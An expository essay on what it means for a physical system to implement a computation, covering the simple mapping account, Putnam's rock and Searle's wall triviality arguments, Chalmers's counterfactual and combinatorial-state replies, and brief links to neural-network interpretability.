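# Whether a physical system computes a function only relative to a chosen set of inputs

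## What it means for a physical system to implement a computation

Mathematicians study computation in the abstract. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians worked out which functions a fixed procedure can compute, and their theorems hold whatever a computer is made of. But physical machines also compute, and neuroscientists speak of brain regions that compute where the edges lie in a visual scene. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out *implementation*, and they disagree widely about what it takes for that relation to hold.

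Implementing a computation is different from being modeled by a computer. Programs can simulate rivers, ecosystems and planetary systems, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that this does not mean the rivers and planets are themselves computing anything. A theory of implementation should explain what a calculator has that a river lacks, or why the difference is only apparent.

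### Functions, algorithms and states

A function assigns exactly one output to each input in a set called its domain, which is part of the function's definition. Squaring a number and leaving it unchanged are different functions over the whole numbers, since squaring turns 3 into 9, but they are the same function over the domain {0, 1}, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The *input domain* of a claim that a physical system computes a function is the set of inputs the claim covers. It may be much smaller than the set on which mathematicians define the function. For example, a pocket calculator can add only numbers that fit on its display.

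An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, and many algorithms can compute the same function. To sort a list, a machine can find the smallest item, put it first and repeat the search on what remains, or it can split the list in half, sort each half and merge the results. For a list of a thousand numbers, the first method takes about half a million comparisons and the second fewer than ten thousand, but both produce the same sorted list. So a claim about which algorithm a system implements is stronger than a claim about which function it computes, and the outputs alone are not enough to establish it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. A person might do this by adding and carrying, but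 the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

Computer scientists still debate what an algorithm is. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir (2022) reports that most theorists take algorithms to be abstract objects, since programmers can write the same algorithm in two different languages, but that they disagree about which abstract objects algorithms are. For questions about implementation, it is usually enough to think of an algorithm as a set of states with a rule for moving between them.

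The simplest machine of this kind is the finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and any input. A coin-operated turnstile is a good model for one. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks it when it is locked, and a push locks it when it is unlocked. A push when it is locked or a coin when it is unlocked leaves its state unchanged. Some automata have no inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example has two states, 0 and 1, and alternates between them.

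A *trace* is the sequence of states that a machine passes through on one run. The alternating automaton has only one trace from a given starting state, and that trace soon shows all of the automaton's rules. But if somebody pays and walks through the turnstile, the trace is locked, unlocked, locked, which shows only two of the turnstile's four rules. It doesn't show what a push would have done before the coin went in.

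A physical state is the condition of a system at a moment. Philosophers in this debate often mean what Shagrir, following David Chalmers, calls a "maximal" state, which specifies the system's physical makeup in complete detail. Ordinary physical quantities vary continuously, so a system has far more of these states than an automaton has formal ones. Matching the two therefore requires discarding detail by treating a range of temperatures or voltages as a single type. A *labelling scheme* is a rule that groups physical states in this way and assigns a formal state or value to each group.

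### The simple mapping account

Hilary Putnam gave one of the earliest answers to the question about implementation in the 1960s. Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. On this account a physical system implements a computation when two conditions hold:

1. There is a mapping from the system's physical states, suitably grouped, to the formal states of the computation.
2. The transitions match. If the computation's rule leads from state *s₁* to state *s₂*, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to *s₁*, it goes next into a physical state that maps to *s₂*.

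The second condition is easy to write down. Let *L*(*p*) be the formal state that the labelling scheme assigns to the physical state *p*, let next(*p*) be the physical state that follows *p*, and let *δ* be the computation's rule. Then the requirement is that

*L*(next(*p*)) = *δ*(*L*(*p*)).

Letting the physics run for a step and then reading off the label must give the same answer as reading off the label first and then applying the rule.

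An engineer tests an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire. She sets the inputs to each combination of 0 volts and 5 volts, waits for the gate to settle, and measures the output. She then labels 0 volts as 0 and 5 volts as 1.

| First input | Second input | Output | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 |
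| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 |

The last column is the truth table for AND, whose output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. The gate has effectively no memory, so the relevant transitions are from each pair of input voltages to the resulting output voltage. All four transitions match the truth table, so the gate implements AND on the simple mapping account.

Real wires are never at exactly 0 or 5 volts, so a typical scheme might count anything from 0 to 2 volts as low and anything from 3 to 5 as high, and leave the range between them unlabeled. Manufacturers guarantee a valid output only for valid inputs, so they guarantee nothing about the output when an input is at 2.5 volts. The labels are also a convention, and if we swap the 0s and 1s throughout, the same gate computes OR.

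The account applies equally to automata, programs and Turing machines (Turing's idealised computers, which read and write symbols on a tape), and it explains how silicon and brass gears could run the same computation. But its conditions are too easy to meet. The first requires only that *some* mapping exist, however contrived. The second is an ordinary "if … then" statement, which counts as true of any state the system never enters. Putnam himself later used these weaknesses to argue that a rock implements every finite automaton that takes no inputs. His is the best-known *triviality argument*, an argument that nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation, so that saying a system implements a particular one tells us nothing.

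Most philosophers have responded by requiring more than a mapping. Frances Egan's *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* adds a causal condition, that being in the physical states that realise a function's arguments must *cause* the system to go into the state that realises its value. Defenders of the semantic account add that only states that represent something can be computational states. Defenders of the mechanistic account require a mechanism whose parts have the function of carrying out the computation, as the heart has the function of pumping blood. The causal and mechanistic accounts disagree about a computer that is programmed to compute *f* but breaks down and produces the wrong output. On the causal account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the machine has computed some other function *g*, whereas on the mechanistic account it has failed to compute *f*,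 which is closer to what its owner would say.

### Neural networks, activations and circuits

Much of the recent work on implementation concerns artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI. A network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Developers design the training process but do not choose the method that the trained network uses, and interpretability researchers try to find out what that method is. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the mechanistic branch of this research as translating a network's inner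 computations into algorithms that people can understand. Much of this work involves looking for *circuits*, which are parts of a network or brain said to carry out a particular task. In a network, a circuit is typically a small set of neurons and some of the connections between them.

When researchers say that a network implements an algorithm, they usually mean that its activations do, rather than the voltages in the underlying chips. Activations need a labelling scheme just as voltages do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) works through a small network in which two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, feed a pair of neurons with activations max(0, *x₁* − *x₂*) and max(0, *x₂* − *x₁*). Both activations are 0 when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. If we label the pair 1 when its two activations are equal and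 0 when they are not, the pair implements a test of whether the inputs are the same. Neither neuron implements this test alone, and the algorithm's variable appears only once somebody groups the two and ignores the size of the positive activation.

Geiger and colleagues observe that neural networks are good for testing theories of implementation because researchers can record and alter every activation, which nobody can do with the neurons of a living brain. Their theory uses this access by replacing a mapping alone with causal abstraction, which requires that changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the simpler algorithm.

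### Two places or four

"The gate implements AND" looks like a statement about two things, a gate and a function. Its form is

*S* implements *C*.

But the engineer needed two further items before she could check anything. She needed a set of inputs to try, and she needed a rule for turning volts into 0s and 1s. With those written in, the statement has four places:

*S* implements *C* over input domain *D* under labelling scheme *L*.

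For the gate, *S* is the piece of silicon and *C* is AND. *D* contains the four combinations of low and high voltage, and *L* maps low to 0 and high to 1.

Someone who prefers the two-place version has to account for *L* without giving it a place of its own, and there are two ways to do this. The first is to say that *S* implements *C* if the transitions match under *some* labelling. This is the simple mapping account, and it risks making implementation trivial because it allows any labelling. The second is to allow only labellings that meet conditions drawn from a theory of causation, representation or mechanism. The alternative to both is to keep the place for *L* and state its value each time, much as physicists state a speed relative to a frame of reference.

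*D* raises a similar problem, though philosophers have paid it less attention. Requiring a match on *every* input for which *C* is defined is too strict for addition, since no finite machine can add arbitrarily long numbers. If a match on some domain is enough, the requirement is far too weak, because that domain could contain a single input. And if *D* is the set of inputs the system has actually received, then what a calculator computes depends on which calculations people have entered.

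Implementation need not be a matter of choice, even if both places stay open. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and she chooses neither speed. Similarly, once *D* and *L* are fixed, measurement settles whether the gate's outputs match the truth table. Any choice is in how someone fills the places. On the philosopher John Searle's view, as Shagrir recounts it, observers assign computations to physical systems, and there is nothing computational in the physics for science to discover. The opposing view is that something about the system, or about the purpose of the enquiry, makes some ways of filling the places better than others. This is easy to believe of a manufactured gate, because its data sheet settles the voltages and the labels before anyone measures anything, but the visual cortex has no such specification.

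### What turns on the answer

Much of the philosophy of mind depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Chalmers has defended what he calls the computational sufficiency thesis, which holds that implementing the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. If he is right, a theory on which rocks implement every computation implies that rocks have minds. Shagrir adds that the problem also affects more modest theories. A psychologist may claim only that some brain processes are computational, but if everything computes everything, that claim is true and tells us nothing about brains.

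For people who interpret AI models, the stakes are more practical. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms enables them to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. They hope that such knowledge will help people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and anticipate what the systems will do in untested situations. In the four-place notation, these hopes concern *D*. Researchers typically identify a circuit by studying a network on a particular collection of inputs, so an engineer who builds a monitor around that circuit is assuming that the claim about it also holds on the inputs users will actually send.

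## Putnam's argument about machines without inputs

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam set out to prove that a rock implements every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs. A machine without inputs has no input domain, so we can remove *D* from "*S* implements *C* over *D* under *L*". Once the rock and the automaton are fixed, only the labelling scheme is left to choose, and the proof relies on almost complete freedom in choosing it.

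In the 1960s Putnam proposed that mental states are computational states. The proof was part of his later attack on that idea, and he did not think that rocks have minds. As Shagrir points out, the proof is a *reductio*, in which the absurd conclusion counts against the theory of mind that leads to it.

In the 1970s, before Putnam's proof, the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water sitting in the sun. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the example, so much happens in the water at the microscopic scale that, for a brief period, this activity might match a human program by chance. Putnam's proof does not depend on such a coincidence.

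### The proof

As quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), the theorem covers every ordinary open system, every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs, any number of steps *n*, and any stretch of time that divides into *n* parts. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, so rocks, walls and chairs all qualify.

Putnam starts from two physical principles. The principle of continuity holds that electromagnetic and gravitational fields have no sudden jumps, except perhaps at isolated points. The principle of noncyclical behaviour holds that a system's maximal state, meaning its complete physical condition, never repeats. This is so, he argues, because nothing can shield an ordinary object from the radiation and gravity of natural clocks such as the solar system. He presents the noncyclical principle as true of all ordinary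 large objects, but not as a law of nature.

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The automaton runs through the sequence ABABABA in seven steps. Putnam divides the time into seven one-minute intervals. Let *s₁* be the set of all maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to but not including 12:01, *s₂* the set for the next minute, and so on up to *s₇*. Because the rock never repeats a maximal state, no state belongs to two of these sets.

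| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock is in | *s₁* | *s₂* | *s₃* | *s₄* | *s₅* | *s₆* | *s₇* |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The last row comes from pooling the sets into two larger states:

*a* = *s₁* or *s₃* or *s₅* or *s₇*

*b* = *s₂* or *s₄* or *s₆*

If we label *a* as A and *b* as B, the rock goes through ABABABA. (Putnam used the same letters for the physical and formal states. The lower-case letters come from *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996), the best-known reply to the proof.) The argument does not depend on the particular rock or automaton. If the automaton's run were ABCCCCC, we would label *s₁* as A and *s₂* as B, and group the other five sets together as C.

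Putnam also wanted being in *a* to *cause* the rock to go into *b*, and he uses continuity to argue that it does. Suppose the rock's interior at 11 o'clock were surrounded by the surface conditions of 12 o'clock. The fields just inside the surface would be those of 11 o'clock and the fields on the surface those of 12, so they would jump across the whole boundary, which continuity forbids. Putnam infers that each set of surface conditions fits only one interior. A mathematically omniscient being who knew that the rock was in *a* and knew the surface conditions at that moment could therefore work out the rock's exact maximal state. Given the surface conditions from then on and the laws of nature, this being could calculate that *b* comes next. Putnam thought that causal connection in mathematical physics amounts to no more than this.

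### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion in a few sentences. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as WordStar. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any program the brain runs.

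That is nearly all of Searle's argument. He does not describe the pattern, show that it exists, or say how big a wall has to be. Shagrir calls the reasoning "somewhat loose" and notes that it conflates the claim that everything is a digital computer under some description with the claim that this particular wall runs this particular program.

The philosopher Jack Copeland later supplied a proof on Searle's behalf, which *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz, 1998) explains. We run WordStar on a real computer for some number of steps and record the contents of every register, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. We then choose parts of the wall to stand for the registers and pair each recorded value with the state of the matching part at the corresponding moment. This is Putnam's method applied to a machine with many parts. Copeland did not accept the result. He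 objected that the recorded computer does all the computing, and this led him to propose restrictions on labelling schemes.

Searle's main claim, that computation depends on an observer, relies less on his example of a wall running WordStar than his critics sometimes suppose. He allowed that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations between program states, would probably rule out the example, but he thought no tighter definition would answer his main objection. The replies to Putnam below can therefore refute the wall example without refuting Searle's main claim.

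### Testing the physical premises

Chalmers accepts both of Putnam's principles for the sake of argument, but Ronald Chrisley does not. In *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, Chrisley notes that continuity belongs to classical physics, as Putnam admits, and leaves others to judge how much quantum physics would damage the proof. He spends more time on the claim that the rock's state never repeats.

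The argument depends on the claim that the rock's state never repeats. If *s₂* and *s₃* overlapped, some maximal state would belong to both *a* and *b*, and the rock would have to be in A and B at once. Signals from a clock guarantee that the state never repeats only if they differ at every moment, like a time stamp, or if the rock's state somehow records how many have arrived. Chrisley's counterexample is a flip-flop, a device that switches between two states each time a pulse arrives and never enters a third, however many identical pulses it receives. Signals from different clocks can also cancel each other, or fade before they arrive. Putnam could make the premise true by definition by counting the time as part of the state, but then two "different" states might not differ in any way inside the rock.

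These are fair criticisms of a claim about *every* open system, but they are weaker against the same claim about a rock. The proof requires that the rock's state not repeat during the seven minutes in question. A rock that is steadily warming in the sun meets that condition without depending on a distant clock, because it is hotter in each minute than in any minute before. Chalmers similarly grants that even if some systems do repeat themselves, it would be remarkable enough if all the others implemented every automaton.

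Putnam's notion of causation is harder to defend. Chrisley discusses Putnam's own example, in which a man called Smith either drops a stone on a glass while his face twitches, or neither drops the stone nor twitches. Anyone who knows the laws and the surrounding conditions can infer that the glass will break from the twitch just as reliably as from the dropping of the stone. Putnam accepts that, on the notion of causation he borrows from physics, the twitch is therefore as closely connected to the breakage as the stone is. Chrisley replies that a notion that doesn't distinguish causes from coincidences is not a notion of causation, and that people who see causes everywhere will naturally expect to find every system computing.

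### The complaint about unnatural states

A more immediate objection for many readers is that *a* is not a real state of the rock. An engineer who counts everything from 0 to 2 volts as "low" is grouping neighbouring values of one quantity. But Putnam's *a* groups the rock's conditions at 12:00, 12:02, 12:04 and 12:06, which have nothing in common except that the automaton has to be in state A at those times.

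Chrisley illustrates the complaint with a steel ball that someone claims is running Mycin, an early medical expert system. The claim is backed by a description of which states of the ball correspond to which states of Mycin, and this description might take up a thousand times as much disk space as Mycin itself. If its author could use it to answer queries as Mycin would, the answers would come from the description, not the ball. Chrisley adds that labels of Putnam's kind cannot be used to predict anything. Nobody can say which physical condition will count as B between 12:07 and 12:08 until the rock has reached it.

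Chalmers nevertheless does not rest his case on unnaturalness. He doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support his argument, and he needs an objective one because whether something has a mind should not depend on which groupings people find tidy. He also rejects the related charge that Putnam's states change over time. The clock times only identify a state such as *s₃* as a certain collection of physical conditions. If the rock returned to one of those conditions next week, it would be in *a* again.

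His caution makes sense for a theory of minds, but other philosophers have looked for the line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godfrey-Smith suggests that physical states with the same label must be physically similar. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) require that each physical state carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as its label does. The warming rock fails their test because one can tell from its temperature, but not from the label A, whether it is in the first A or the third. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* offers another rule for when two physical states may implement the same computational state.

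Scheutz thinks that critics such as Chalmers have missed the main point of Putnam's construction. He argues in later work, which Shagrir discusses in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, that the grouping of states matters most, and that without limits on it even simple, finite systems can be seen as implementing infinite computations. The clock-and-dial construction below gives some support to this view.

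### One run and the whole state table

Chalmers's own objections concern what the rock would do in other circumstances. The simple mapping account requires only that whenever the rock is in *a* during the seven minutes, *b* follows. Chalmers wants the transition to be reliable, so that if the rock were in *a*, however it got there, it would go into *b*.

Putnam's rock is not reliable in this way. Suppose that at 12:02, while the rock is in *a*, somebody kicks it into a stream. It cools, and at 12:03 its condition belongs to none of the seven sets, so it has no label. The labels fitted one history of sun, wind and passers-by, and the proof does not cover any other. Putnam's omniscient being can predict *b* only because it knows what will happen at the rock's surface over the next minute, including whether anyone kicks it. Chalmers regards this as cheating, since knowing everything that will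 act on the rock in the next minute is not much different from being told its next state.

A kick into a stream would also stop a laptop, and Chalmers leaves open whether his condition should make an exception for extraordinary circumstances. But a laptop goes through the same steps on a cloudy day as on a sunny one, and Putnam gives no reason to think that the rock would.

Chalmers's other objection is about states that the rock never enters. Consider an automaton with four states and this *state table*, a list of the rule for every state:

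| Present state | Next state |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | A |
| C | D |
| D | C |

When started in A, this automaton also produces the trace ABABABA. So do fifteen other four-state automata with the same rules for A and B, because C and D could each lead to any of the four states without affecting the run. Putnam's labelling matches the trace, but the trace does not determine which of the sixteen automata the rock is supposed to implement.

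No condition of the rock has the label C or D. If we gave the label C to some condition that the rock never enters, the simple mapping account would count both "C leads to D" and "C leads to A" as satisfied. So Chalmers strengthens the definition of implementation. The labelling scheme must supply physical states for every formal state. For every rule in the table, being in a state with the first label must also cause the system to go into a state with the second. This is a *counterfactual condition*, because it covers transitions that may never take place.

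Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states. Its trace shows both of its rules, so unvisited states are not a problem for it. Chalmers replies that Putnam meant the example to stand for all automata, and most automata of any practical interest do not visit all their states in a single run.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full theorem and defends only the weaker result that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a given program on a given input. He argues that this result is enough to show that no computational theory can explain conscious experience.

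Putnam anticipated an objection about counterfactuals. In the main text of his book, he considered the requirement that if the system had *not* been in *a*, it would *not* have gone into *b*. The requirement comes from David Lewis's theory of causation, on which we judge such statements by the possible worlds most similar to our own. Putnam answered that "possible world" and "similar" are even vaguer than the notion of computation they are meant to clarify.

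Chalmers replies that his condition does not depend on similarity. It concerns what happens when the system is in *a* in all or at least most circumstances, whether or not they resemble the actual ones. He compares it to the law of gravity, which holds for any two masses anywhere. A force that appeared only between 12:00 and 12:07 today would not be a law. Chrisley adds that Putnam's own account of causation refers to a system's "possible trajectories", so Putnam can hardly object to all talk of possibilities. Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument. The phrase "all or at least most circumstances" is somewhat imprecise, but so is an engineer's claim that a switch is reliable, which is still meaningful.

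### A clock and a dial

After making these objections, Chalmers shows that a slightly different object can meet them if it has a clock and a dial. A *clock* is a subsystem that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever is happening around it. A *dial* is a subsystem that can be in any of several states and stays in whichever one it starts in. Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably contain both. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and patterns of radioactive decay might provide a clock.

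Write [*i*, *j*] for the state in which the clock is at its *i*th position and the dial is at position *j*. With each tick the clock moves on and the dial stays where it is, so

next([*i*, *j*]) = [*i* + 1, *j*].

To implement the four-state automaton above when the dial is actually at 1 and the automaton starts in A, we label [1, 1] as A, [2, 1] as B, [3, 1] as A, and so on. This run never reaches C or D, which form a separate cycle. So we choose one of them, say C, as the label for [1, 2], and label [2, 2], [3, 2], and so on by following the automaton's transitions from C.

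| | Clock at 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A | … |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D | C | … |

All four rules now hold. In any state labelled A, the dial is at 1 and the clock is at an odd position. The next tick moves the clock to an even position and leaves the dial at 1, which puts the system in B, and the tick after that returns it to A. With the dial at 2, C leads to D and D to C for the same reason. On the actual run the dial stays at 1 and the system never enters C, but if somebody had set the dial to 2 beforehand, it would have gone through CDCDC. A change in the weather makes no difference, because the clock keeps going.

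The method works for any automaton without inputs. Let *q_j* be the formal state that begins row *j*, and let *δ* be the automaton's rule, as before. The label of [*i*, *j*] is the result of applying *δ* to *q_j* a total of *i* − 1 times. One more tick means one more application of *δ*, so

*L*(next(*p*)) = *δ*(*L*(*p*))

for every labelled state *p*, visited or not. If C led to A instead of D, the second row would read C, A, B, A, and a third row beginning with D would supply the missing state. The dial never needs more positions than the automaton has states.

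If the clock has a last position, the state there has a label but no successor, so the transition rule for that label fails. Chalmers avoids this by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain. A hand going round a twelve-hour dial would not be enough. It could handle a cycle of two, three or four formal states, but with a cycle of five, the one o'clock position would need a different label the second time round. The argument therefore still needs Putnam's premise that states never repeat, but only the clock has to satisfy it.

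The clock avoids most of the earlier complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal account disqualifies a rock warming in the sun, because the sun's heat causes the changes and one temperature does not cause the next. A clock, however, moves from each position to the next by its own mechanism. The labels can also be used for prediction, because anyone can write the table down the day before and say what the label will be at the thousandth tick. The complaint about grouping remains. A clock reading of 5 gives more information than the label A, so Anderson and Piccinini's condition would exclude the construction, although the causal and counterfactual conditions do not.

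Chalmers concludes instead that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing a mind. Each state of such an automaton has exactly one successor, so each starting state leads to a single path, which must end in a cycle because there are finitely many states. The whole state table consists of a few of these paths, some of which may join. The states also have no parts that a physical system would have to match separately. Geiger and colleagues observe that Putnam's and Searle's arguments both assumed computations with undivided states like these. A physical system can match one path just by continuing to enter new states, and it can match several if it can also start in several ways.

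Even requiring lawful transitions therefore rules out very little when a machine has no inputs. A physical system must meet more conditions to implement a turnstile than a clock, because a turnstile's next state depends on what people do to it and a clock's does not.

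## Machines that must respond to inputs

Putnam accepted that his theorem does not extend to automata with inputs and outputs, such as a turnstile, because a system that implements one must at least be able to receive the inputs and produce the outputs. He also accepted that we cannot label inputs and outputs as freely as he had labelled the rock's internal states, since our purposes in describing a machine usually restrict the choice.

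Putnam claimed that a system implements an automaton if its outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as the automaton's do. This is surprising because very different automata can behave identically. Chalmers describes one that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that exhaustively checks whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, a box that prints zero for every number implements both automata, so it is also testing for primes.

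Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system is organised inside, and they count this as an advantage over behaviourism, which considers only dispositions to behave. Putnam concluded that if the right behaviour is enough to implement any internal organisation that would produce it, the two views are equivalent.

### A record of every input

Putnam's argument for the limited claim follows a single run, as before. Suppose a locked turnstile receives a coin and then two pushes. The automaton goes to unlocked, then locked, then stays locked, so we label the physical states that follow in that order. The difficulty is that these labels may be wrong for inputs that nobody supplied. For example, we could label the positions of a clock inside the turnstile, which would be enough for a machine without inputs. The clock's second position gets the label "unlocked" because somebody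 inserted a coin. If that person had pushed instead, the clock would have reached the same position, but the correct label would have been "locked".

Chalmers repairs the argument by ensuring that different inputs lead to different physical states. He defines an *input memory* as a subsystem that enters a distinct state for every possible sequence of inputs. A device that records each input in a list would qualify. He then shows that every physical system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton whose input-output dependencies it shares. Those dependencies must hold for every sequence of inputs the system could receive, not only the one it does receive.

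Take an ordinary turnstile whose mechanism has only two states. Its output is what the arm does when someone pushes it, which is to turn or to hold. We add a paper strip on which the machine prints C for each coin and P for each push. Now consider a different automaton, which also keeps track of whether an even or an odd number of people have gone through:

| Present state | After a coin | After a push |
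|---|---|---|
| L1 (locked, even) | U1 | L1, arm holds |
| U1 (unlocked, even) | U1 | L2, arm turns |
| L2 (locked, odd) | U2 | L2, arm holds |
| U2 (unlocked, odd) | U2 | L1, arm turns |

The arm moves exactly as it does in the two-state automaton, and nothing in the mechanism counts people. But the strip can carry the labels for either automaton:

| Strip | blank | C | P | CC | CP | PC | PP | CPC |
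|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state label | L | U | L | U | L | U | L | U |
| Four-state label | L1 | U1 | L1 | U1 | L2 | U1 | L1 | U2 |

To label a strip, we start the automaton in its initial state, feed it the letters on the strip in order, and write down the state it ends in. If *r* is the strip so far and *i* is the next input, the new strip is *ri*, and

*L*(*ri*) = *δ*(*L*(*r*), *i*),

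where *δ* now gives the next state from the present state and the input. The equation holds for both possible inputs, including the one that doesn't arrive. No strip ever needs two labels, because each strip can have come from only one shorter strip, the one without its last letter. The outputs are also right, since the two automata move the arm in the same way after every sequence of coins and pushes. So the turnstile implements the four-state automaton. By the same method it implements an automaton that counts people in sevens, or in thousands.

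Further dial positions again represent the states that the automaton cannot reach from its initial state. At each of these positions, the machine must produce the outputs that the automaton would produce if it started in the corresponding state.

A box that prints zeros therefore implements the prime-tester if it is given a strip and a dial. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but thinks we must accept it. An obvious objection is that the strip doesn't affect the output, since the arm would move the same way without it. Chalmers considers requiring internal states to be causally relevant to what the system does, but he doubts this would help, because a genuine prime-tester that always outputs zero also does many calculations that don't affect its output.

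He also argues for Putnam's conclusion without using a strip. By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output dependencies implement a common simpler one. In the example, merging L1 with L2 and U1 with U2 turns the four-state automaton into the two-state one. Suppose that a system's mental properties depend only on the simplest automaton that produces its behaviour. Then two systems that behave alike must be mentally alike. A functionalist has to reject either that supposition or the idea that finite-state automata are the right description of a mind.

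### Behaviour without organisation

Adding inputs removes part of the triviality. The claim that an object computes the turnstile's function can be false, and anyone can test it with a coin. But once the object behaves correctly and the record is in place, every automaton with that behaviour fits equally well, so claims about the object's internal organisation remain trivial. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that these claims matter most to cognitive scientists, who often agree about what people can do but disagree about how they do it.

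The turnstile test also assumes that we know what counts as a coin. Sprevak distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the requirement on inputs and outputs. The weak reading requires only that some mapping exists. A thin layer at the surface of a rock is itself an open system whose state never repeats, so we can label its successive states as coins, pushes and movements of an arm. This brings back nearly all of the original triviality. The strong reading requires inputs and outputs of a specified physical type, such as keystrokes and printed text for a word processor, and a brick wall does not meet this requirement.

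The strong reading has its own drawback. Shagrir notes that if the physical type of the output is part of the computation, a robot with metal arms can never be computationally equivalent to a person with biological ones. Internal organisation also remains trivial under the strong reading, and this result may not even require an input memory. According to Sprevak, Godfrey-Smith's *Triviality arguments against functionalism* reaches a similar result under less demanding conditions.

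### States with separate parts

Chalmers attributes the result to the kind of automaton involved. The states of a finite-state automaton have no internal structure, so "L1" is only a name. A real computer's state consists of the contents of many memory cells, and a brain's state consists of the states of billions of neurons, each affected by others.

Chalmers therefore proposes the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of components [*s₁*, *s₂*, …, *sₙ*]. Each component has a rule that determines its next value from the current list and any inputs, though the rule often depends on only a few neighbouring components. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical part for each component, and Chalmers stipulates that these parts occupy different regions of space. The parts must also change as the rules require whatever combination of values they start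 from, including combinations that never occur.

Mathematically, these automata can do nothing that finite-state automata cannot. Sprevak shows this by turning each list into a single number, using the components as exponents of successive primes. The list [2, 1, 3] becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1,500. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so we can recover the list from the number. An ordinary automaton whose states are these numbers has the same transitions. If the combinatorial version is harder to implement, the difficulty must come entirely from the requirement for separate parts.

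A tiny example shows how much that demand adds. Let an automaton have two components, each 0 or 1, which exchange values at every step:

[*x*, *y*] → [*y*, *x*].

Consider an automaton with two binary parts, *x* and *y*, in which, whenever *x* is 0, its next value is the current value of *y*. If we treat the automaton as having four undivided states and no inputs, it is trivial, and a clock with a dial implements it. Now suppose the left half of a rock carries *x*, the right half carries *y*, and each half contains its own clock. The left half is in condition *a*, labeled 0, and the right half is in a condition labeled 1. At the next step the left half moves to condition *a′*, which must therefore be labeled 1. But if we had set the right half to a condition labeled 0 without changing the left half, the left half would still have moved to *a′*, which would then need the label 0.

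This is the same conflict as between the coin and the push, but recording outside inputs does not resolve it, because the left half has to respond to the right half. Chalmers makes the same point about a system that keeps an input memory in every part. Once we combine the state of one part with different states of the others, the labels are no longer correct. Ten two-valued components have 1,024 combinations of states, and the components must interact correctly from all of them. Chalmers concludes that very few physical systems will implement a complex automaton of this kind, even one without inputs or outputs.

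### Attempts to bring triviality back

The first counterexample is Chalmers's own. Suppose that every part of a system records the whole previous state of every part, together with the input. With three parts, the state [*a*, *b*, *c*] and the input *I* lead to

[*abcI*, *abcI*, *abcI*].

A change in any part now affects all of them, so each part enters a new condition that can take whatever label the automaton requires. The labels never conflict, but each part roughly triples in size at every step, and after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers argues that any construction that ignores the automaton's actual rules must grow this way, so nobody will ever encounter one. He still thinks a good definition should exclude such constructions. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, but he leaves the details to others.

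Sprevak argues that much more ordinary systems can satisfy the definition. He considers several adjoining regions of an open system, one for each component. Putnam's argument implies that each region implements any finite-state automaton we like. If we treat the borders between regions as inputs and outputs in the weak sense, we may label their conditions freely. We can then choose the labels so that whenever the regions have one list of values, they next have the list that the automaton requires. Sprevak adds that this argument is not hard to extend to transitions that never occur.

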